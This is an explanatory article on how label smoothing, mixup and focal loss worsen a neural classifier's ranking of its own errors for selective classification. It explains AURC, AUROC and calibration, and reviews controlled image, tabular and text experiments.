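# How label smoothing, mixup and focal loss affect a classifier's ability to rank its own errors

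## Confidence scores, calibration and the three training methods

A neural classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes and gives a probability as a measure of its confidence. Label smoothing, mixup and focal loss are three common training methods that alter the training data or the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes). They often make a classifier more accurate or bring its probabilities closer to how often it is right, but experiments since 2021 have shown that they can also make those probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. This ranking matters when a system passes its least confident cases to a person. For example, a program that refers doubtful scans to a doctor is of little use if its mistakes are among the scans it is most confident about.

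### From logits to a confidence score

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ numbers, one per class, called logits. A logit $z_k$ can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier might assign logits of 4, 2 and 1 to the classes cat, dog and fox. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts cat, the class with the largest logit (the top logit). The probability of that class, 0.844, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The MSP depends only on the gaps between the top logit and the others, so adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change it.

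Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, describe the MSP as arguably the most popular confidence score. Other scores computed from the same logits include the difference between the two largest probabilities, the largest logit, and the negative entropy of the probability distribution. Logit normalization, which Cattelan and Silva propose as a fix for models with a poor MSP, also uses these logits.

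Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For one training example with label $y$, this loss is $-\sum_k y_k \ln p_k$. The label is normally "one-hot", meaning 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class, so the loss reduces to $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the network gives to the true class. If the picture above shows a cat, the loss is $-\ln 0.844 = 0.17$. If it shows a fox, the loss is 3.17. A network trained this way is the cross-entropy baseline, against which the three methods are usually compared.

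### Rejecting the doubtful inputs

In selective classification, the system answers only when the confidence score reaches a threshold. The rest of the inputs go to a person or a slower procedure. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if errors tend to get lower scores, also lowers risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Cattelan and Silva examined these curves for classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. At a 2% error rate, one model could answer 36.2% of the images and another 61.9%.

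The area under this curve, AURC, condenses it into one number, and lower is better. On a test set of $N$ predictions, sorted from most to least confident, the discrete formula (as in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2024)) amounts to

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\text{errors among the } n \text{ most confident predictions}}{n}$$

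AURC is the average of the error rates for the most confident prediction, the two most confident, the three most confident and so on. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) interprets it in practical terms as the selective risk to expect from a system whose operator picks the coverage uniformly at random.

AURC mixes accuracy with ranking, though. Even a perfect ranking, with every error below every correct answer, has to let the errors in as coverage approaches 100%. Geifman and colleagues (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, calculated the resulting floor. For a large test set and an overall error rate $r$ it is about $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$, which comes to 0.021 at a 20% error rate and 0.005 at 10%. Halving the error rate thus cuts the floor to a quarter before ranking enters into it, and a more accurate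 model can have the better AURC while ordering its errors worse. For a training method that raises accuracy and harms ranking, this is exactly the wrong kind of summary to rely on alone. Geifman and colleagues subtract the floor and call the remainder excess AURC. The normalized version, NAURC, goes one step further:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{r - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}$$

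The denominator contains $r$ because a random order has, on average, the same error rate $r$ at every coverage. A perfect ranking therefore scores 0, a random one scores 1, and one worse than random scores above 1.

AUROC, a different measure, does not depend on accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, so it is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for a random one and 0 for a fully reversed one. AUROC weights all such pairs equally, whereas AURC gives much more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. Among ten predictions, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the AURC and an error in last place adds 0.010. The two measures can therefore rank two models differently. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) reviews a series of papers that criticize one measure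 or the other on such grounds and propose replacements, and the debate is unresolved.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow showed in 1970 that the largest class probability is the best score for rejection if the true probability $P(k \mid x)$ of every class $k$ is known for every input $x$. Chow's rule predicts the most probable class and rejects the input if that class's probability falls below a threshold. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, explain that the largest probability is the chance that the prediction is right, so the rule rejects the inputs most likely to be misclassified.

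For a given coverage, a system minimizes its expected errors by accepting inputs whose chance of being classified correctly is above a threshold and rejecting those below it. Suppose it instead accepts an input with a 30% chance of error and rejects one with a 10% chance. Swapping the two decisions would leave coverage unchanged and lower the expected number of errors. When no such swap remains, the system is following the threshold rule. Chow's formulation assigned penalties to errors and rejections. If these are 1 and 0.2, answering has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of being right exceeds 0.8.

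Costs like these are hard to state in many applications, so an operator may prefer to fix a maximum error rate and maximize coverage, or to fix the coverage and minimize errors. Franc and colleagues proved that all these formulations share the same optimal strategy, apart from some randomizing among inputs exactly on the threshold. They also proved that a score works as well for rejection as the true probability of error if it puts the inputs in the same order, as any strictly increasing function of that probability does.

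Even this best score does not achieve the perfect ranking used to compute the AURC floor. Among inputs whose top class has a true probability of 0.8, one prediction in five is wrong, and the input contains no information about which. Rabanser and Papernot separate this irreducible noise from what they call ranking error, the difference in expected accuracy between the inputs the system accepted and an equally large set of the inputs most likely to be classified correctly. A better confidence score could recover the accuracy lost to ranking error.

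Networks only estimate $P(k \mid x)$, and Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule can lose its optimality when the estimates are wrong. If a classifier overestimates one class and underestimates another, a single threshold accepts too many inputs of the first and too few of the second. They tried separate thresholds for five classes of farmland in remote-sensing images that combined optical and radar measurements, and got higher accuracy than with a single threshold at rejection rates of up to 20%. The comparison favours their method, because they tuned the thresholds on the same test data they used to compare the two rules, and five thresholds will fit a test set better than one. However, the principle that estimation errors can make a single threshold suboptimal does not depend on this experiment.

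The MSP is the network's estimate of the quantity in Chow's rule. With unlimited data, the expected cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax outputs equal the true class probabilities, so a network that reached this minimum would have an optimal MSP. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) calls the MSP a natural choice for this reason and adds that it has performed reliably against the alternatives in practice.

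### Calibration and ranking are different properties

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy: of all the predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one divides the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ equal bins, sorts the predictions into them by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there:

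$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, so fuller bins weigh more.

Calibration does not guarantee good rejection, as an example with ten predictions shows. Suppose two models each get eight of the ten right, and calibration is measured with ten bins.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
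| Confidence of the eight correct predictions | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Confidence of the two errors | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| ECE | 0.176 | 0.012 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0 |
| AURC | 0.031 | 0.486 |

All of Model A's scores fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1, where the average confidence is 0.976 and the accuracy is 0.8. Its ECE is therefore 0.176, which is poor. But its two errors are its two least confident predictions, so rejecting those two removes every error. The error rate is zero among the top one through top eight predictions, 1/9 among the top nine and 2/10 among all ten. These ten rates average 0.031, the lowest value possible with two errors in ten predictions.

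Model B has an average confidence of 0.812 and an accuracy of 0.8, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated. But its two errors have its highest confidence scores. Rejecting the two least confident predictions therefore removes two correct ones and raises the error rate from 20% to 25%. Model B's NAURC is about 2.7, far worse than that of a random order.

Model B's ECE is low because of the width of the bins. Bins one hundredth wide would separate 0.81 from 0.82 and raise its ECE to 0.316 (they would also change Model A's, to 0.192). A third model, which gives every prediction a confidence of exactly 0.80 and is right 80% of the time, avoids this artefact. Its ECE is zero with any bins, but its confidence is useless for rejection, with an AUROC of 0.5. Calibration requires only that confidence match accuracy on average over a group of predictions, so a calibrated model may still be unable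 to rank its correct predictions above its errors.

Applying a strictly increasing function to the confidence scores can change calibration, but it never changes their order. Halving Model A's scores raises its ECE from 0.176 to 0.312 and leaves AUROC and AURC unchanged. Xia and colleagues give a more extreme example, where raising the true probability to the thousandth power gives a score that is absurd as a probability but still optimal for rejection. No strictly increasing function can fix Model B's ranking, because it will always map 0.82 to a higher value than 0.81.

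Temperature scaling, the standard way of calibrating a finished network, comes close to being such a function. It divides all logits by one constant $T$, chosen on held-out data, before the softmax. This never changes the predicted class, and it can change the order of the MSPs only when there are three or more classes, because the new MSP then depends on how the remaining probability was spread among the other classes. For example, logits of 1, 0 and −10 give an MSP of 0.73, and logits of 2, 0 and 0 give 0.79. With $T = 2$ the MSPs become 0.62 and 0.58, which reverses their order. Rabanser and Papernot find that calibration methods of this sort have little effect on the gap to a perfect ranking, since they rarely change the order.

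### How the three methods change training

Label smoothing is the oldest of the three. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced it while improving an image classifier. Their complaint was about one-hot labels. Cross-entropy with a one-hot label reaches its minimum only when the true class has a probability of exactly 1, and no finite logits achieve that, so training keeps pushing the correct logit away from the others. They expected this to cause overfitting and to leave the network too confident to adapt. The remedy is to mix the one-hot label with the uniform distribution:

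$$y'_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With three classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, label smoothing changes the label for a picture of a cat from (1, 0, 0) to (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). The loss for that picture is lowest when the cat logit exceeds each of the others by $\ln 28$, or about 3.3, and a larger gap increases the loss. On ImageNet, where $\varepsilon = 0.1$ leaves 0.9001 on the true class and 0.0001 on each of the other 999, Szegedy and colleagues measured an error rate about 0.2 percentage points lower with label smoothing. Some later papers spread $\varepsilon$ over the wrong classes only, which would give the cat 0.900 and the others 0.050, but the difference between the two versions is negligible when there are many classes.

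Mixup came from a worry about memorization. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, pointed out that large networks can memorize their training data, even with random labels, and that their predictions can change drastically when someone alters an input very slightly. Mixup trains on blends. It draws two examples at random and a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and forms

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

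With $\lambda = 0.7$, mixup blends a cat picture and a dog picture into one image with the label 0.7 cat, 0.3 dog. If the network gives that image the probabilities from the earlier example (0.844 cat, 0.114 dog), the loss is $0.7 \times 0.17 + 0.3 \times 2.17 = 0.77$. Mixup draws the weight $\lambda$ from a Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution. At $\alpha = 1$, every weight is equally likely. Smaller values of $\alpha$ make weights near 0 or 1 more likely, so most blends are close to one of the original images, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, mixup approaches ordinary training.

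Mixup improved accuracy more than label smoothing did. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes, Zhang and colleagues used it to cut the error rate of an 18-layer network from 25.6% to 21.1%. They also tested the memorization claim by replacing a fifth of the labels in the ten-class CIFAR-10 with random ones. After 200 passes through the data, the ordinary network had a test error of 16.6%, compared with 6.4% for one trained with strong mixup ($\alpha = 8$).

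Focal loss has a less obvious origin. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, were building a system that finds objects in photographs by examining something like 100,000 candidate locations per image, nearly all of them empty background. The network soon classifies the background well, but each easy location still contributes a little loss, and added together these small amounts swamp the few locations that contain anything. Focal loss shrinks the contribution of examples the network already handles:

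$$\text{focal loss} = -(1-q)^{\gamma}\ln q$$

At $\gamma = 0$, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. At $\gamma = 2$, the value Lin and colleagues preferred, the loss on an example with $q = 0.9$ is multiplied by $0.1^2$ and drops from 0.105 to 0.00105. An example with $q = 0.1$ keeps 81% of its loss, 1.87 out of 2.30. The hard example's loss is about 22 times the easy one's under cross-entropy and about 1,770 times under focal loss. RetinaNet, the detector they trained with focal loss, matched the speed of earlier single-stage detectors and was more accurate than the slower two-stage ones.

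### The calibration claims of 2019 and 2020

Label smoothing, mixup and focal loss were all introduced for purposes other than calibration. They came to be used for it because Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern networks were accurate but badly overconfident. One-hot labels seemed a plausible cause, and methods that soften the labels or put less weight on easy examples seemed to offer a remedy during training, with no separate calibration step. In 2019 and 2020, three papers each recommended one of the methods for calibration.

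Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing calibrated a network about as well as temperature scaling and could replace it. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, reported that mixup reduced overconfidence on image and text data. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, argued that cross-entropy keeps increasing the size of the logits after the network has learned to classify its training data, which makes its wrong answers on new data increasingly confident. Focal loss weakens this effect, and they proved that a general form of the loss is an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between label and prediction minus $\gamma$ times the entropy of the prediction, so minimising it favours more spread-out probabilities.

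The table gives some of their ECE values. The last column shows what temperature scaling did for the baseline without any change to training.

| Source | Network and data | Method | Baseline ECE | ECE with the method | Baseline ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Müller and colleagues | Inception-v4, ImageNet | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
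| Thulasidasan and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Mixup, α = 0.5 | 0.049 | 0.035 | – |
| Thulasidasan and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Mixup, α = 1 | 0.049 | 0.091 | – |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Focal loss, γ = 3 | 0.175 | 0.051 | 0.034 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | Tree-LSTM, film-review sentences | Focal loss, γ = 3 | 0.074 | 0.161 | 0.026 |

The improvements depended on how strongly each method was applied. All three methods lower confidence, which helps an overconfident network but hurts one that was already nearly calibrated. In experiments by Thulasidasan and colleagues, mixup at $\alpha = 1$ made the network underconfident and almost doubled the ECE. Label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ also made calibration worse, raising the ECE from 0.049 to 0.066 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.023 to 0.089 on CIFAR-10. Müller and colleagues found that label smoothing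 improved calibration, but their baseline ECE on CIFAR-100 was 0.150, so there was three times as much overconfidence to remove.

Focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ lowered the ECE in ten of the eleven pairings of network and dataset that Mukhoti and colleagues tested. The exception was the film-review sentences, where the best temperature after focal-loss training was 0.5. A temperature below 1 sharpens the probabilities, so this network had also become underconfident. Focal loss alone beat a temperature-scaled baseline in only three of the eleven pairings. When the focal-loss networks were temperature-scaled too, they beat it in eight, which is a fairer measure of the method's benefit.

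Thulasidasan and colleagues also tested whether mixup's calibration benefit came from blending the images or blending the labels. When they blended the images but gave each blend the hard label of the nearer original, the benefit disappeared. Mixup was therefore improving calibration largely by softening the labels, as label smoothing does.

Good calibration results led researchers to recommend these methods for rejection. Thulasidasan and colleagues suggested combining mixup with classifiers that decline to answer, and judged it highly effective wherever predictive uncertainty matters. As Model B shows, an ECE cannot justify that recommendation. When other researchers later measured the ranking directly, they found that all three methods could make it worse.

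## What controlled experiments found

In a controlled test, researchers train the same network on the same data several times, once with ordinary cross-entropy and once with each method, and then compare how well the networks rank their errors. Comparing pretrained models from public collections can't isolate the effect, because those models also differ in architecture, data and length of training. Most of the controlled evidence comes from three research groups, and nearly all of it concerns images.

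### Five image datasets

Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021), in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, suspected that calibration methods improve the ECE by lowering all confidence scores, which would bring the scores of right and wrong answers closer together. They call the separation between these scores "refinement" and measured it with AUROC. They trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and one architecture each on STL-10 (photographs in ten classes), CUB-200 (200 species of bird) and ImageNet, for a total of nine pairings of network and dataset. They used ε = 0.05 for label smoothing (0.1 on ImageNet), α = 0.2 for mixup and γ = 3 for focal loss, mostly following earlier calibration papers.

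The table gives the reported AUROC values in percent, averaged over three training runs where available. The spread between runs was not reported for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | Baseline | Label smoothing | Mixup | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 90.9 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 93.8 | 73.5 | 90.1 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 92.1 | 73.6 | 89.0 | 91.7 |
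| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 85.0 | 82.6 | 83.6 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 85.7 | 82.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 87.1 | 81.4 | 85.8 | 86.6 |
| STL-10 | VGG-16 | 87.2 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 85.9 |
| CUB-200 | ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 86.1 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 86.8 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 85.2 |

Label smoothing lowered the AUROC in all nine pairings. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, it fell from 93.8 to 73.5, so a random error outranked a random correct answer 26.5% of the time, up from 6.2%. Mixup and focal loss did less damage, but each still lowered the AUROC in eight pairings. The exception for both was ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, where they exceeded the baseline by less than the standard deviation between runs.

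For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered the AUROC by 15 points but improved three other measures. Accuracy rose from 93.7% to 94.1%, ECE fell from 4.8% to 3.9%, and the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, fell from 0.109 to 0.105. A researcher who checked only those three measures would have missed the problem and recommended label smoothing.

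In other cases, calibration got worse as well. Label smoothing raised the ECE of ResNet-50 from 2.7% to 3.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.4% to 5.9% on ImageNet. Focal loss raised it to 8.2% on ImageNet and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. As in the earlier calibration studies, this happened where the baseline was already fairly well calibrated.

Label smoothing did 15 to 20 points of harm on CIFAR-10, but only 1 to 2 points on STL-10, CUB-200 and ImageNet. Singh and colleagues suspected that overfitting was responsible for the difference. Their baseline networks classified 99.99% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 77.9% of the ImageNet ones. Overfitting may be part of the explanation, but training accuracy alone can't account for the pattern, because the baselines also reached 99.4% on CIFAR-100, where the harm was only 2 to 6 points.

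The CIFAR comparisons are also flawed because the methods used different learning-rate schedules. Singh and colleagues lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) in steps, dividing it by 5 each time for the baseline and mixup but by 10 for label smoothing and focal loss. This could explain some of the difference on CIFAR. On ImageNet, where every method used the same schedule, label smoothing and focal loss were still about 1.6 points worse each. Those runs were not repeated, so a difference of that size is less certain than the large ones on CIFAR-10.

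They then tested the networks on newer images that other researchers had collected by the same procedures as the original datasets. These sets are harder because they differ slightly from the training data. On CIFAR-10.2, a newer version of CIFAR-10, the AUROC of VGG-16 was 83.4 for the baseline, 74.1 with label smoothing, 80.3 with mixup and 77.7 with focal loss. On ImageNet-v2, the values for ResNet-50 were 85.0, 83.7, 84.8 and 83.1, in the same order. Label smoothing cut the ECE on ImageNet-v2 from 8.1% to 3.6% but worsened the ranking. The damage thus persists under a mild change in the data. It is about as large as before for label smoothing on ImageNet and smaller on CIFAR-10.

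### The same training schedule for every method

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, avoided the learning-rate problem by using one schedule for all methods. They trained every network for 200 passes through the data and averaged three runs. On CIFAR, they used the same strengths for each method as Singh and colleagues, which makes the two studies easy to compare. They tested six architectures: four fairly large ones, including the more recent ConvMixer, and two compact ones, MobileNet-v2 and EfficientNet.

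The table gives the AURC on CIFAR-10, multiplied by 1,000.

| Network | Baseline | Label smoothing | Mixup | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 9.9 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| WideResNet | 4.9 | 16.7 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| DenseNet | 6.2 | 19.4 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| ConvMixer | 8.3 | 18.5 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 9.7 | 14.5 | 10.4 | 11.6 |
| EfficientNet | 16.2 | 24.6 | 16.2 | 18.9 |

Label smoothing increased every network's AURC (the selective risk averaged over all coverages) by between 50% and 240%. For ResNet110, AURC rose from about 1.0% to about 2.5%. Mixup and focal loss had much smaller effects, some of them too small to distinguish from chance. Focal loss raised ResNet110's AURC from 0.99% to 1.07%, but the AURC varied by about 0.13 percentage points between runs, both for the baseline and with focal loss. Mixup did not change EfficientNet's AURC.

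The methods improved calibration, as their proponents had promised. In the same experiments, mixup reduced the ECE of ResNet-110 from 4.1% to 3.0%, and focal loss reduced it to 1.6%. Zhu and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found the same negative effect on ranking.

Temperature scaling, applied to the ordinary baselines for comparison, lowered the AUROC by 0.2 to 1.8 points across six pairings of network and dataset when the temperature was chosen on held-out data. Even choosing the temperature on the test data itself, to get the best ranking, raised the AUROC by less than a quarter of a point. Temperature scaling therefore does not help with rejection, but it does much less harm than label smoothing, which lowered the AUROC of the same three networks on CIFAR-10 by 8 to 9 points.

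*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) later repeated the comparison on three of the architectures with a different learning-rate schedule, and the result held after retraining. The same four researchers wrote both papers, so this was not an independent replication. The table shows the change in AUROC from the baseline, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Network | Label smoothing | Mixup | Focal loss |
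|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet110 | −8.7 | −3.9 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | −9.6 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | −10.4 | −3.3 | −0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet110 | −2.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | −1.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

These numbers help show how much the uneven learning rates affected the results of Singh and colleagues. Label smoothing does serious damage on CIFAR-10 even when every method gets the same schedule, so the schedule didn't create the effect, though it may have enlarged it. Focal loss made VGG-16 6.4 points worse on CIFAR-10 in Singh and colleagues' experiments, but it made no network more than 1.4 points worse on that dataset in either study by Zhu and colleagues. Either VGG-16 is unusually sensitive to focal loss or the schedule caused some of the 6.4-point difference.

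On CIFAR-100, mixup and focal loss changed the AUROC by less than a point, about as much as networks in the first study varied from run to run. The CIFAR-100 results alone give little reason to worry about either method.

### Why the metrics can disagree

For ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, mixup made the ranking of errors worse as measured by excess AURC, which rose from 49.7 to 53.4 (again times 1,000). The AURC improved, falling from 89.1 to 87.4, but mixup also raised accuracy by about two points, which lowers the AURC by itself. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses excess AURC as its main measure for this reason.

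Excess AURC still depends partly on accuracy, because even a random ranking produces less of it when there are fewer errors to misplace. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) interprets it alongside a measure of classification performance and does not treat it as independent of accuracy. The NAURC, which adjusts for this dependence, rises from about 0.22 to about 0.25 in this example. Mixup made the network more accurate but slightly worse at ranking its errors, and in the raw AURC the accuracy gain outweighed the worse ranking.

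The metrics disagree more sharply on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues also reported the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR-95), which is the share of errors that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of correct predictions pass. Lower is better. In the first study, mixup improved the FPR-95 of ResNet110 from 45.0% to 41.2% but worsened its AURC from 9.9 to 15.1. Label smoothing left the FPR-95 almost unchanged at 44.8% but more than doubled the AURC.

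FPR-95 depends on a single threshold near the bottom of the ranking. The accuracies reported in the later study give approximate counts at that threshold. Per 10,000 test images, the baseline ResNet110 got about 9,430 right and 570 wrong. A threshold that accepted 95% of the correct predictions also accepted 43.3% of the errors, or about 247. With mixup, the network made about 531 errors, and its own 95% threshold accepted 216 of them. Both networks answered about 92% of the images, but the mixup network had the lower selective risk, 2.3% against 2.7%.

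FPR-95 doesn't register where the accepted errors lie within that 92%, but AURC depends heavily on it. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, write AURC as a weighted average of the errors:

$$\text{AURC} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln\bigl(1 - G(s)\bigr)\cdot \ell\bigr]$$

Here $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, $s$ is the confidence score, and $G(s)$ is the share of inputs with a score no higher than $s$, so $1 - G(s)$ is the share ranked above an input with score $s$. An error's weight is $-\ln 0.01$, or 4.6, if 1% of the inputs rank above it, 0.69 if it is in the middle of the ranking, and 0.08 if 92% of the inputs rank above it.

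A few errors can therefore change the AURC a lot. In the later study, mixup raised the AURC of ResNet110 by 6.8 (times 1,000). Moving 15 errors out of 10,000 predictions from the 92% mark to the 1% mark would raise it that much, and wouldn't change the FPR-95 if those errors passed the threshold both before and after. The real shift must have involved more errors moving shorter distances, because the AUROC fell by almost four points and 15 errors couldn't have caused that.

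On CIFAR-10, label smoothing and mixup worsened AURC and also substantially lowered AUROC, which weights all pairs equally. The heavy weights in AURC therefore affect the apparent size of the harm more than its direction. Zhou and colleagues argue that the order among highly confident examples often means little, and they designed a training loss that ignores it. Their argument would be a strong reason to doubt the harm if only AURC had worsened.

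The malware study compared excess AURC with AUGRC, a related measure based on the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong. AUGRC gives less weight to errors at the very top of the ranking, but the two measures ordered the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The comparison involved malware detectors, not the three training methods, but it suggests that the choice between two whole-curve measures matters less than the choice between either of them and a single threshold.

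The network trained with mixup made fewer errors than the baseline at 92% coverage and at full coverage, but its AURC was higher (worse). Its risk-coverage curve must therefore cross the baseline's at some lower coverage. Mixup would be the better choice for a system that rejects only the 8% of inputs it is least confident about, but could be the worse choice for one that rejects half.

### Varying only the strength of label smoothing

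Singh and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues each used one smoothing strength per dataset. Xia and colleagues varied the strength and held everything else fixed, which shows whether more smoothing does more harm. They trained all their networks with simple recipes and left out mixup and similar blending techniques because these also change the labels. On ImageNet, they compared ordinary training with smoothing strengths of ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, using a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. They tuned on 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images and evaluated on the other 40,000.

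They also tested networks on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which the network must classify every pixel as road, pavement, car or another class. They sampled 5,000 labelled pixels at random from each of 400 evaluation images, because neighbouring pixels resemble one another, and used the same pixels for every network.

In all three settings, label smoothing made the classifier worse at ranking its own errors, and stronger smoothing made it worse still. This trend is better evidence that smoothing causes the harm than a single comparison would be, especially since nothing else in the training recipe changed. The transformer was also affected, so the problem is not limited to convolutional networks.

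At 100% coverage, the networks trained with label smoothing had a slightly lower risk than the baseline. As the confidence threshold rose and coverage fell, the baseline's risk dropped faster and was soon lower than that of the smoothed networks. Relative to the remaining risk, the gap was widest among the most confident predictions. Label smoothing therefore helps systems that answer nearly everything, but does most of its harm in systems that reject many inputs because their errors have serious consequences.

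On ImageNet, every network that Xia and colleagues trained with label smoothing had a coverage close to zero when selective risk was limited to 1%. To see how this can happen, suppose that 2% of a network's most confident tenth of predictions are wrong and that these errors are spread evenly through that tenth. Raising the threshold to accept only the top twentieth, or even the top hundredth, leaves the error rate at 2%. The risk can fall below 1% only where the system accepts so few images that, by chance, it gets them all right. If the first error in the ranking comes after 50 correct answers and the risk then stays above 1%, the coverage at the limit is 50 out of 40,000 images, or about 0.1%.

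Coverage can fall to near zero after only a small rise in risk. In the example, 98% of the most confident predictions are still correct. Where a risk-coverage curve is nearly flat, a small vertical shift can greatly change the coverage at which it crosses a fixed risk limit. With a 1% limit, the system can hardly answer anything, but an operator who can tolerate 5% would see a much smaller effect.

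In one Cityscapes scene, the baseline network and the network trained with label smoothing both misclassified part of a pavement as road. The baseline gave those pixels low confidence, so a threshold could have caught them, but the smoothed network ranked them among its most confident predictions. The smoothed network's error is much more dangerous in a driving system that hands over control when confidence is low, even though both networks have the same accuracy on that patch.

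Switching to another simple score doesn't avoid the problem. Xia and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with the entropy of the probabilities and with a score based on the sum of their squares. Label smoothing degraded both in much the same way as it degraded the MSP, which remained slightly better than either.

The evidence is limited because the published results are mostly curves, with no table of AURC values and no stated variation between repeated runs. Xia and colleagues retrained their networks with new random seeds and data splits between the preprint and the final version, and they warn that the numbers may differ slightly. Still, the harm increases smoothly across several strengths in different architectures, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

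### Small tests on tables and text

In smaller experiments, Xia and colleagues found the ImageNet pattern again with a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, except that label smoothing didn't improve its accuracy. They also trained small networks on two tables of customer data, one to predict the outcome of a bank's marketing calls and the other to predict whether visitors to an online shop would buy something. Label smoothing worsened the AURC on both tables, though less than on images, and barely changed accuracy.

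The tabular data may have been easier to fit. Accurate networks also make few errors on small test sets, and a curve built from few errors is imprecise. Results could change with different starting weights or a different order of the training examples.

The risk-coverage curves also crossed on text. A recurrent network trained to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative made fewer errors overall with label smoothing, but it had a worse AURC and made more errors among its most confident answers.

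These three experiments show that label smoothing can harm rejection outside image classification, but not how much harm it would do at the usual strength of ε = 0.1. Xia and colleagues used ε = 0.6, which in a two-class problem changes the labels from 1 and 0 to 0.7 and 0.3, because they needed a large value to narrow the gap between the labels noticeably. Results from a small recurrent network also provide little evidence about large language models, which have far more classes (one for each possible next token) and learn from far more data.

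### Later results and near-misses

Work from 2025 and 2026 adds less than one would hope, partly because many papers measure something close to error ranking rather than error ranking itself.

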